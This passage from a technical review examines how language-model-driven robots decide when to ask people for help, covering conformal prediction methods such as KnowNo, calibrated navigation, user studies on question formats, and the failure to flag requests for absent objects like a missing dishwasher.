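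The team also argued that the share of tasks in which a robot asks for help is a poor measure on its own, because a good robot should ask whenever the instruction is ambiguous, and its question should be sensible. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple, the correct option is in the set, but the apple makes it a bad question. They counted needless and badly formed questions separately. The table shows the results in per cent for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks that included safety hazards, with a coverage target of 85% for the two conformal methods.

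| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective planning with conformal prediction | Introspective planning, model picks the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option in the set | 84.5 | 87.5 | 96.5 |
| Asked for help | 77.5 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| Asked when the instruction was clear | 51.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Set included an option that didn't fit the instruction | 51.0 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
| Wrong when it acted without asking | 35.3 | 21.6 | 3.8 |

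KnowNo asked for help on about half of the clear instructions, and introspective planning nearly eliminated those questions. Despite the improvement in the last row, KnowNo and introspective planning with conformal prediction each made mistakes without asking in about 8% of all tasks. KnowNo acted without asking in about 22% of tasks and was wrong in 35% of those. Introspective planning with conformal prediction acted without asking in 37% of tasks and was wrong in 22% of those.

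Letting the model choose the set of options directly, without conformal prediction, gave the best results. A conformal threshold must be loose enough to keep the correct option in hard cases, so it lets irrelevant options through in easy ones. However, the direct method does not let users set the error rate, and it does not guarantee equally good results on a different set of tasks. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and list closing the gap as future work.

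### Asking for a demonstration

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever option the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. The robot samples ten possible movements from its policy, and a separate network predicts what the camera would show after each one. A VLM describes the predicted outcomes in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The VLM then estimates which outcome matches the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

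Conformal prediction produces the set of plausible options, and the robot responds in one of three ways:

- If one movement remains, it carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to guide the arm by remote control, and uses the recording to improve its policy.

The team found that asking a VLM directly for probabilities gave overconfident answers. If someone says to put the block in the hole on their dominant-hand side and every sampled movement goes to the right, the VLM tends to choose the right-hand hole. The system therefore asks the VLM to list what the person might mean, including the left-hand side if they are left-handed, and to estimate how likely each meaning is. It then scores the movements for each meaning and combines the results.

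They calibrated the system on 80 scenes, half of them with ambiguous instructions, and tested it on 40. In a task where a real arm put a cup into one of two bins, asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version that never asked, a difference of three trials out of 20 per condition.

This method also required less hands-on help than two other ways of collecting corrections. In the cup task, a person controlled the arm for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when the person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its policy disagreed. But the team counted each spoken question as a single step, however long it took to answer, so these figures leave out much of the time spent talking. Nobody tested an instruction that named a missing object. With such an instruction, all ten movements would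 be wrong, and the robot might ask for an impossible demonstration.

Researchers have since applied similar ideas to VLAs. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) runs a VLA on whole tasks, records whether they succeed, and uses the results to set the level of uncertainty at which the VLA should ask an expert. One reason for using whole tasks is that a small uncertain movement early on can cause a failure much later.

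### Calibrated navigation

A robot that follows directions through a building may make a dozen choices in a row, and one wrong turn changes everything it sees afterwards. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, showed that prediction sets can fall short of their coverage target if developers calibrate on individual steps and ignore this dependence. With a 70% target, the sets for DUET, the navigation model from Section 5, shrank to about one option each and contained the correct move at only 61% of the steps.

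The method scores each route by its hardest step, much as KnowNo does with plans. It also divides each step's scores by 2 minus the model's highest probability, so the set includes more options when the model is less sure. With a 90% target, DUET's sets contained the correct move at 96.5% of the steps in unfamiliar buildings, but they averaged 6.7 moves. A question with nearly seven options is hard to answer, so in practice the set size works better as a signal to ask an open question.

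In the simulation, the helper always knew the correct next move, and DUET asked for help whenever its set was larger than a chosen size. Ask rates and success rates are in per cent.

| When DUET asked | Ask rate | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 71.2 |
| More than 15 moves in the set | 6.4 | 76.9 |
| More than 8 moves | 32.3 | 91.1 |
| More than 1 move | 68.7 | 98.8 |

Additional questions help less as the robot asks more often. Raising the ask rate from zero to 6.4% increased the success rate by about 0.9 points for each added point of asking. The gain was about 0.5 points between 6.4% and 32.3%, and only 0.2 between 32.3% and 68.7%. A household might reasonably choose the middle setting, 32.3%.

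A real helper would sometimes be wrong or absent. The team also tried the different set sizes on the same buildings they report results for. When the calibration routes came from buildings in DUET's training data and the test routes did not, whole-route coverage fell below the guaranteed target in five of six combinations of model and dataset. A robot calibrated in one set of homes and sold into others would face the same problem.

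*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration in object navigation without involving a person. A VLM scores the directions the robot could move in, and the system discards those below a conformal threshold. If none remain, the robot goes back to an earlier point and tries a direction it had passed over. To set the threshold, the team ran 500 simulated searches and looked for the route to each target whose lowest-scoring move scored higher than that of any other route.

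In 200 simulated searches in HM3D buildings, the robot succeeded 86.0% of the time with calibration and 81.0% without it. In two real apartments, it succeeded in 20 of 24 searches (83.3%) with calibration and 16 of 24 (66.7%) without it. Its second chances made it travel farther. It travelled 29.2 metres on average in the HM3D buildings, while STRIVE, another recent system, travelled 17.6 metres and succeeded in 82.5% of searches.

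The formal guarantee for the real robot was only a 55% chance of keeping a successful route, based on a threshold from simulated homes. The guarantee also assumes that a route to the target exists, so it doesn't help decide when to stop looking for something that isn't there.

### How people answer

The tests above used helpers who were simulated or cooperative. Studies with ordinary people show that the form of a question matters. In *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to find a particular object, such as one cabinet in a home with several. It first collects up to five candidates, then asks yes-or-no questions that divide them, such as whether there is a television on top, and discards the cabinets that don't fit each answer.

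In an online study with 20 people, yes-or-no questions took a median of 2.69 seconds to answer and open questions took 9.25 seconds. All 20 preferred the yes-or-no version, perhaps partly because it needed fewer questions (13 against 27 over five objects). Based on the medians, a person spent about 7 seconds per object answering yes-or-no questions and 50 seconds answering open ones.

In a second study, 14 of 20 people preferred to wait and answer all the questions together rather than one by one during the search. The participants were volunteers in their twenties and thirties who looked at a picture of the target on a screen, and no robot was present.

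Quick answers are also easy to get wrong. In simulated searches, the robot's success rate fell from 23.7% to 17.1% when the team reversed one answer in five. The success rate of a method that asked open questions about every candidate barely changed, falling from 17.5% to 16.9%. One wrong "no" can permanently rule out the right cabinet, whereas a longer answer usually contains other correct details. Replacing one answer in five with "I don't know" did less harm, lowering the robot's success rate to 21.2% and raising the average number of questions from 2.2 to 2.8.

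Errors like these would weaken KnowNo's guarantee, which assumes that people answer correctly. If the kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of tasks and people chose the wrong option one time in ten, its success rate could fall by nearly 7 percentage points.

Asking questions also can't make up for a poor search. In 436 of the 634 searches that failed, the right object was not among the candidates when the robot began asking. Kwon and colleagues found that their robot could sometimes recover by looking for more candidates, but only if the person's answers ruled out all the ones it had.

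A robot's questions burden people beyond the time it takes to answer them. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, had 30 people memorise ten words and walk to a workstation while a robot fetched the pen they needed there. When the robot asked them on the way which station they were going to, their memory suffered only slightly, but they rated the robot less helpful and more distracting.

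Two features of the experiment may have made the robot look worse when it asked questions. The trial without questions always came first, when people were fresh. The robot also brought the right pen whatever the person answered, so the question had no visible benefit. A robot that clearly avoided a mistake by asking might get a better rating.

The wording of a request matters too. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) compared ways for a street robot to get help from passers-by. In that study, 21 participants found spoken requests clear, but 16 mentioned rudeness in their comments and five found the requests abrupt. One worried that the robot might hurt people who didn't comply. Strangers in the street have less reason to help than a robot's owner does. In a user study for *VADER* (2024), a system in which robots ask for help when they get stuck, participants believed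 they could help when asked.

Researchers know less about repeated requests. *Help, Anyone?* (2016) pointed out that most earlier work assumed a robot would need help only once. If a household gave a robot 20 instructions a day and it asked for help with about 67% of them, it would interrupt the household about 13 times a day. Answering would take at most two minutes in total, at 3 to 9 seconds per question.

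### Matching questions to the stakes

As with the plan checks in Section 9, whether the robot should interrupt someone with a question depends on how bad a mistake would be. If p is the chance that the robot's best guess is right, and the answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when a wrong action is more than 1 / (1 − p) times as bad as an interruption. For the microwave, where p is 0.48, that is about twice as bad, and putting a metal bowl in a microwave easily meets the condition. If p were 0.95, a mistake would have to be more than 20 times as bad.

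KnowNo applies the same threshold to every task, however harmful a mistake would be. A developer could calibrate dangerous tasks separately and allow fewer errors on them, but each group of tasks would then need its own labelled scenarios. A 1% error rate would require at least 99 scenarios for a group. With fewer, the threshold could not exclude any option, so the robot would have to ask for help every time.

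## Why a confidently imagined object does not trigger a request for help

With KnowNo, a robot asks for help only when several options remain plausible, so it doesn't ask if its planner is sure of a step that depends on an imagined object. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the knives in the dishwasher, but the kitchen has no dishwasher. As in the microwave example in Section 10, an option needs a probability of at least 0.3 to stay in the prediction set. The planner might give these probabilities:

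| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A: put the knives in the dishwasher | 0.92 | Yes |
| B: put the knives in the drawer | 0.04 | No |
| C: put the plates in the dishwasher | 0.02 | No |
| D: pick up the sponge | 0.01 | No |
| E: an option not listed here | 0.01 | No |

Only option A remains, so the robot tries to carry it out without asking. The correct answer is E, because the robot should tell the user that there is no dishwasher.

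A robot can also ask a question that doesn't address whether the object exists. Suppose the planner had split its probability between the dishwasher's cutlery basket (0.50) and its top rack (0.42). Both options remain, so the robot asks which one the person wants. A guest who doesn't know the kitchen could easily conclude from this that the robot has seen a dishwasher. The "not listed" option has too little probability to be kept, so the person would have to notice the mistake unprompted and stop the robot.

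Options like these appear in practice. In one prompt that Ren and colleagues published, the scene has a top drawer and a middle drawer, and one option is to put a Coke in the bottom drawer, which may just be another name for the middle one. But one of the worked examples they give the planner includes picking up kettle chips as an option, when the counter holds only jalapeño chips, rice chips and water.

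### What the guarantee leaves out

The main limitation Ren and colleagues list is that their guarantee assumes the text given to the planner accurately describes the real objects. If a detector reports a cupboard door as a dishwasher, option A is correct according to the text, and changing the threshold cannot reveal the error.

The planner can also ignore text that is correct, as in the dishwasher example. The guarantee can cover this mistake only if the calibration tasks include similar cases. Ren and colleagues used seven types of instruction for their kitchen robot. Some were clear, some were loosely worded, and some had several acceptable answers. Others were unclear about a location, potentially unsafe, or worded so that "it" could refer to either of two things. None asked for something that was missing. In their simulated tabletop tasks, every scene had the same three blocks and three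 bowls. A threshold based on these tasks therefore carries no guarantee for requests for absent objects.

Even with such requests in the calibration data, the guarantee covers only the average over all tasks. Suppose that 5% of tasks involve an absent object and the robot fails all of them. If the prediction set contains the correct option in 89.5% of the other tasks, the overall coverage is:

0.05 × 0% + 0.95 × 89.5% ≈ 85%

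The robot meets its 85% target without ever handling an absent object correctly.

Adding absent objects to the calibration data can even make the robot ask more questions about ordinary tasks. With 400 scenarios and an allowed error rate of 15%, the threshold is the 341st lowest score. Suppose that 20 of the scenarios involve absent objects, and that the planner gives "not listed" almost no probability in any of them. These 20 have the highest scores, so they count among the allowed errors. The threshold then has to cover 341 of the 380 ordinary scenarios (about 90%) instead of 341 of 400 (about 85%). The robot asks for help more often in ordinary scenarios but still doesn't ask about the dishwasher. If 80 of the 400 scenarios involved absent objects, the threshold would fall among their scores and be so loose that the robot would ask about nearly everything.

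### Why the planner's own doubts are a poor guide

KnowNo uses the probabilities of the option letters to measure uncertainty. A robot can instead query the model several times and measure how much its answers vary, or prompt it to state its confidence. All three signals come from the same model that imagined the dishwasher. If the model's output assumes a dishwasher because the instruction mentions one, that assumption will raise the probability of option A, recur in most repeated answers, and lead to high stated confidence.

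Repeated sampling catches errors that vary between samples, but a biased model can give the same wrong answer every time, as with the repeated questions in Section 9. Ren and colleagues tested a baseline that queried the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt, and in some scenarios none of the 20 answers was the correct option.

Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*. They simulated a robot arm at a table and created 100 scenes without the object that the instruction named. In another 100, they made the instruction vague, for example by asking the robot to place "something" over a bowl. One of the methods they tested, CLARA, estimates uncertainty by sampling answers with varied contexts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CLARA asked a question in 70% of the vague cases but only 37% of the cases with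 a missing object. Repeated answers differ when the instruction says "something", because several objects would fit. A request for a missing blue block has one obvious answer, so repeated answers can agree even though the robot cannot carry them out.

A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to what it should ask about. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, asked a VLM to rate how well each object in an image matched a description, and used the ratings to decide which objects to ask a person about. This found the right objects little better than asking in random order. The model gave similar ratings to different objects in the same image and often gave no weight to objects it had wrongly dismissed. Longer reasoning isn't a reliable remedy either, since it generally made GPT-5.4 Mini less likely to refuse impossible requests in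 the Section 2 tests.

### Learning from the model's past mistakes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore estimate the uncertainty outside the VLM, from a record of cases in which people had labelled the right answers. They call the estimator a surrogate. It needs only the VLM's answers, so it works with models whose internal probabilities are hidden. For each object in an image, the VLM decides whether the object matches the instruction, and the surrogate estimates the probability that it really does:

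1. It compares the new case with the stored ones in three ways: by the wording, by how the words relate to the image, and by the image alone. A stored case counts heavily only if it is similar in all three.
2. From these similar cases, it estimates how often an object really matched the description, and how often the VLM accepted objects that did match and objects that didn't.
3. It combines these figures using Bayes' rule.
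4. It adjusts the result so that, among objects with an estimate of 70%, about 70% should be correct matches.

Suppose four of the 20 objects in the similar cases matched the description. The VLM accepted all four, but it also accepted eight of the 16 that didn't match. If it accepts a new object, the probability that the object matches is 4 / (4 + 8), or about 33%, however confident the VLM sounds.

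The surrogate also separates doubt because the VLM often gets similar cases wrong from doubt because the record contains few similar cases. The second kind should alert the robot to unusual requests.

The table shows results on RefCOCO, a set of photographs with descriptions of objects, and RoboRefIt, a similar set of robot scenes. The first score is how often the top-ranked object was correct. The second, AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve), measures how well the probabilities separate correct matches from wrong ones. Both run from 0 to 100.

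| Model and test set | Top choice correct, VLM alone | Top choice correct, with surrogate | AUPRC, VLM alone | AUPRC, with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, RefCOCO A | 78.3 | 79.6 | 69.5 | 80.9 |
| Molmo, RefCOCO B | 67.7 | 70.2 | 41.5 | 57.2 |
| Molmo, RoboRefIt A | 66.9 | 69.1 | 44.4 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, RefCOCO A | 82.6 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, RefCOCO B | 77.3 | 78.6 | 62.2 | 71.6 |

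The surrogate only slightly improved the choice of object, but it made the probabilities much more useful for deciding when to trust that choice.

Repeated sampling, which queried the VLM on five altered copies of each input, also raised Molmo's AUPRC on RefCOCO A to 82.5, slightly above the surrogate's 80.9. Combining the two methods raised it to 88.3. The combination probably helps because repeated sampling reveals unstable answers, while the record reveals mistakes the model makes consistently.

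The record has to resemble the robot's surroundings. With robot scenes as the record for RefCOCO A, Molmo's AUPRC was 69.3, about the same as with no record. When there are few similar cases, the estimate falls back towards the VLM's own prediction, so a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would again depend on that prediction. The record needn't be very large, since about 1,000 images were enough to improve the estimates in one test.

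### Robots that commit too early

The team then used the surrogate on a Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm. The robot sorted objects on a table in ten scenes with seven objects each, giving 70 trials per method. The objects were scattered in half of the scenes and piled in the other half. The instructions were deliberately broad, such as "pick all medical objects", and the robot could ask a person questions, remove objects that were in the way and pick up targets.

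One version of the system planned up to three steps ahead, weighing the value of information against the penalty for asking or moving something. Two simpler versions asked a question when the uncertainty passed a threshold. In the comparison systems, GPT-5.1 decided what to do without the surrogate, either from its own view of the scene or with the team's perception software. Its prompt included an instruction to ask when uncertain and a warning that there might be no matching objects.

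The paper counts failures by cause. The last column assumes that each failed trial appears once in those counts.

| System | Wrong target chosen | Other failures | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with planning | 8 | 2 | 86% |
| Surrogate with threshold, questions by Qwen2.5-VL | 9 | 2 | 84% |
| Surrogate with threshold, questions by GPT-5.1 | 2 | 0 | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 26 | 3 | 59% |
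| GPT-5.1 with the team's perception software | 28 | 3 | 56% |

GPT-5.1 tended to commit early to a wrong target, based on its assumptions about what the instruction meant. Better perception software didn't help, which suggests that the weakness was in its decision to act. GPT-5.1 also wrote the best questions in the comparison, so its problem seems to have been recognising when to ask them. The 70 trials come from only ten scenes, so they are not fully independent, but the gap is large.

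These trials are the closest the study comes to testing absent objects, because the robot had to keep going until it recognised that nothing left on the table matched. But in the main tests the robot was never asked for an object that had not been there at all, and the benchmark scoring is also based on the assumption that each image contains a target.

The method could plausibly handle a missing object because it estimates each object's probability separately. In a home without a kettle, every object can score low, and the robot can rule them all out. Whether it does depends on how it uses the estimates. The team tried one rule that judges each object on its own and another that asks about the five highest-ranked objects in turn. Under the second rule, the robot would still ask the person about an object such as a vase, even if every object scored low.

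### Clarity, familiarity and expected success

Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, also add information from outside the planner. Their method, CURE, feeds the instruction, the scene description and the finished plan to a Llama model and takes the model's internal representation of them. Small networks then use this representation to estimate three quantities:

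- Ambiguity, *a*, runs from 0 for a clear instruction to 1 for an unclear one.
- Expected success, *p*, is the probability that the plan will work. The network learns it from labelled successes and failures.
- Unfamiliarity, *f*, is high if the task differs from the training tasks. One network with fixed random weights converts each task into a list of numbers, and a second learns to predict those numbers for known tasks. Its predictions should be poor when a task is new.

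With the weights the team chose, the overall uncertainty is:

U = 1 − (1 − 0.6a) × p + 30f

Suppose a clear, familiar task has a = 0, p = 0.9 and f = 0.002, which gives U = 0.16. If the instruction were fully ambiguous, U would rise to 0.70.

The team tested CURE on KnowNo's kitchen and tabletop tasks. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's confidence and its actual success, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. It also gives a score for how much success improves as the robot asks for help with more of its least certain tasks, where higher is better.

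| Source of confidence | Kitchen, correlation | Kitchen, help score | Tabletop, correlation | Tabletop, help score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Model reviews its answer in a separate chat | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| KnowNo, probability of the best option | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CURE without unfamiliarity | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
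| CURE | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

CURE predicted success better than the other methods, but its networks had been trained on labelled examples of these kinds of tasks. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it needs new training for other task sets and that its scores need calibrating against real success rates. In the kitchen tasks, much of the gain came from recognising unclear instructions. Adding only a yes-or-no question about ambiguity to KnowNo raised its correlation from 0.34 to 0.43.

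That signal would miss the missing dishwasher, because "put the knives in the dishwasher" names one kind of item and one place. Unfamiliarity would probably miss it too, since loading a dishwasher is an ordinary task and the only unusual feature is that the scene description doesn't include one. Expected success is the signal most likely to catch the problem. If the training data included failed plans with absent objects, the network could learn to lower p for such plans. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.2 would raise U in the example from 0.16 to 0.86. KnowNo's tasks don't include a category for absent objects, so the results don't show whether CURE can learn this.

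### Adding an object check to the score

Another option is to lower the probability of any step whose objects the robot hasn't detected. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model*, start with KnowNo's letter probabilities and multiply each one by a feasibility score. They tried three versions of that score:

- The first is 1 if every object in the option is on the list of detected objects, and 0 otherwise.
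- The second is the average probability that an image model gives to the objects in the option.
- The third is the probability that a language model answers "true" when asked whether the action is possible and safe in the scene.

With the first version, the dishwasher option scores 0.92 × 0 = 0. No other option reaches 0.3, so the prediction set is empty and the robot asks for help.

The second version is weaker because it averages the image model's probabilities. If the model gives the knives 0.95 and the dishwasher 0.05, the average is 0.50 and the option scores 0.46, which is enough for the robot to go ahead. Using the lowest probability instead would reduce the score to about 0.05. A belief that accounts for where the robot has looked, as in Section 1, would be better still. That belief was 0.29 after one failed look, which would give a score of about 0.27 (0.92 × 0.29), just below the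 threshold. A developer would have to recalibrate the threshold for the new scores.

Removing an imagined option can also cause a different error. Suppose the planner gives the dishwasher 0.60 and the sink 0.35. The robot would ask the user if both options remained, but the object check removes the dishwasher, so the robot puts the knives in the sink without asking. The user never learns that the dishwasher is missing. A robot that rejects its most likely option because the object is missing should therefore report this, even if exactly one other option remains.

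In Mullen and Manocha's real-world test, the method reduced requests for help by more than a third at a success rate of 70%. They used KnowNo's tasks, so the result shows that the robot asked fewer questions on ordinary and ambiguous requests, but not whether it asked when an object was missing.

Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, score uncertainty in perception and planning separately. They use conformal prediction to turn the image model's confidence into an estimate of how likely it is to have identified the objects correctly. If the estimate is low, the robot looks again before it plans. In tests on ground vehicles, the full method made the results up to 40% less variable and raised the chance of satisfying the task's rules by up to 5%.

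This could help with a cupboard door that looks like a dishwasher, if the image model is unsure about it. But if the robot has correctly identified the sink, the fridge and every cupboard, the perception score will be high, and the planner can still add a dishwasher that isn't there. Bhatt's team tested navigation, not requests for missing household objects.

### Calibrating absent objects separately

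Since the average hides the failures, a developer could require 85% coverage separately for requests with absent objects and for all other requests. But to choose the right threshold, the robot would need to know whether the object was absent.

The groups therefore have to depend on something the robot can observe, such as whether every object in the instruction is on its list of detections. In the group with an unlisted object, the threshold would probably be very loose, and the robot would nearly always ask. Asking seems right when the unlisted object is a dishwasher but annoying when it is milk in a closed fridge, so a robot should search the likely places before it assigns a request to that group. None of the methods above calibrates its threshold this way, and the idea appears to be untested on absent objects.

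*Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* includes absence in its calibration. The system tracks one probability that the target is absent and another that it is present but not yet seen. It keeps any explanation with a probability of at least about 0.06, a threshold calibrated on 20 episodes. The robot may pick up an object only if that object, in one particular position, is the sole explanation left, so the probabilities of "absent" and "not yet seen" must both be below the threshold.

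In simulation, the system correctly declined to pick anything up in all five trials where the target was absent. Without the option to decline, it failed all five. Removing the conformal rule's calibrated threshold had no measurable effect in this small test, as the system still succeeded in those five trials and its total stayed at 19 successes in 25.

Declining a task is also easier than recognising that its target is absent. One comparison system passed all five absent-target trials but never retrieved a target in plain view. The main system's observations don't help it distinguish "absent" from "not yet seen" either, because each one multiplies both probabilities by the same amount. Only discovering a new object changes their ratio.

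### Asking whether the object exists

The best direct evidence supports checking separately whether an object exists before the planner chooses a step. The system by Rana, Agarwal and colleagues stores objects in a scene graph, the kind of map that SayPlan used in Section 9. The language model can't read the whole graph and has to request specific entries, such as all purple bowls. If the result is empty, it can call a function to report a missing object. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked a question when it should have. The last column shows how often the robot also completed the task after asking about a missing object.

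| Method | Two matching objects | Vague instruction | Missing object | Missing object, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARA (repeated sampling) | 48 | 70 | 37 | 33 |
| ProgPrompt, with the option to ask | 26 | 79 | 48 | 31 |
| Inner Monologue | 70 | 95 | 81 | 48 |
| Whole scene graph in the prompt | 32 | 68 | 44 | 36 |
| Step-by-step look-ups | 77 | 99 | 96 | 86 |

The same model with the same information detected 44% of missing objects when it was given the whole graph and 96% when it had to look them up. An empty result is hard to overlook, but the model can more easily assume that an object is somewhere in a long list. The TRUST-NAV tests in Section 9 showed a similar difference between look-ups and a full map.

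The last column depends on what the robot asked, because a trial continued only if the robot correctly identified the kind of problem. The robot then received the missing information. Inner Monologue asked a question in 81% of the cases with a missing object but completed only 48%, so it seems to have often asked about the wrong thing.

Another experiment also used two robots that could each see only part of the table. A robot that couldn't see a block could ask the other before deciding what to do. Step-by-step look-ups succeeded in 75% of these trials, compared with 59% for the next best method. Asking the other robot is a useful step before telling the user that an unseen object doesn't exist.

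All of these tests ran in simulation with a few objects on a table. The scene graph comes from a vision-language model, so any errors in it carry over into the robot's answers, as with the checks in Section 9. The paper doesn't give separate results for the 100 clear scenes, so it doesn't show how often the robot asked about objects that were there.

The system's question also differs from KnowNo's. In one example, the robot says that it can't find a purple bowl and asks where to put the block instead. The person then knows what the robot couldn't find and can correct it if it overlooked the bowl.
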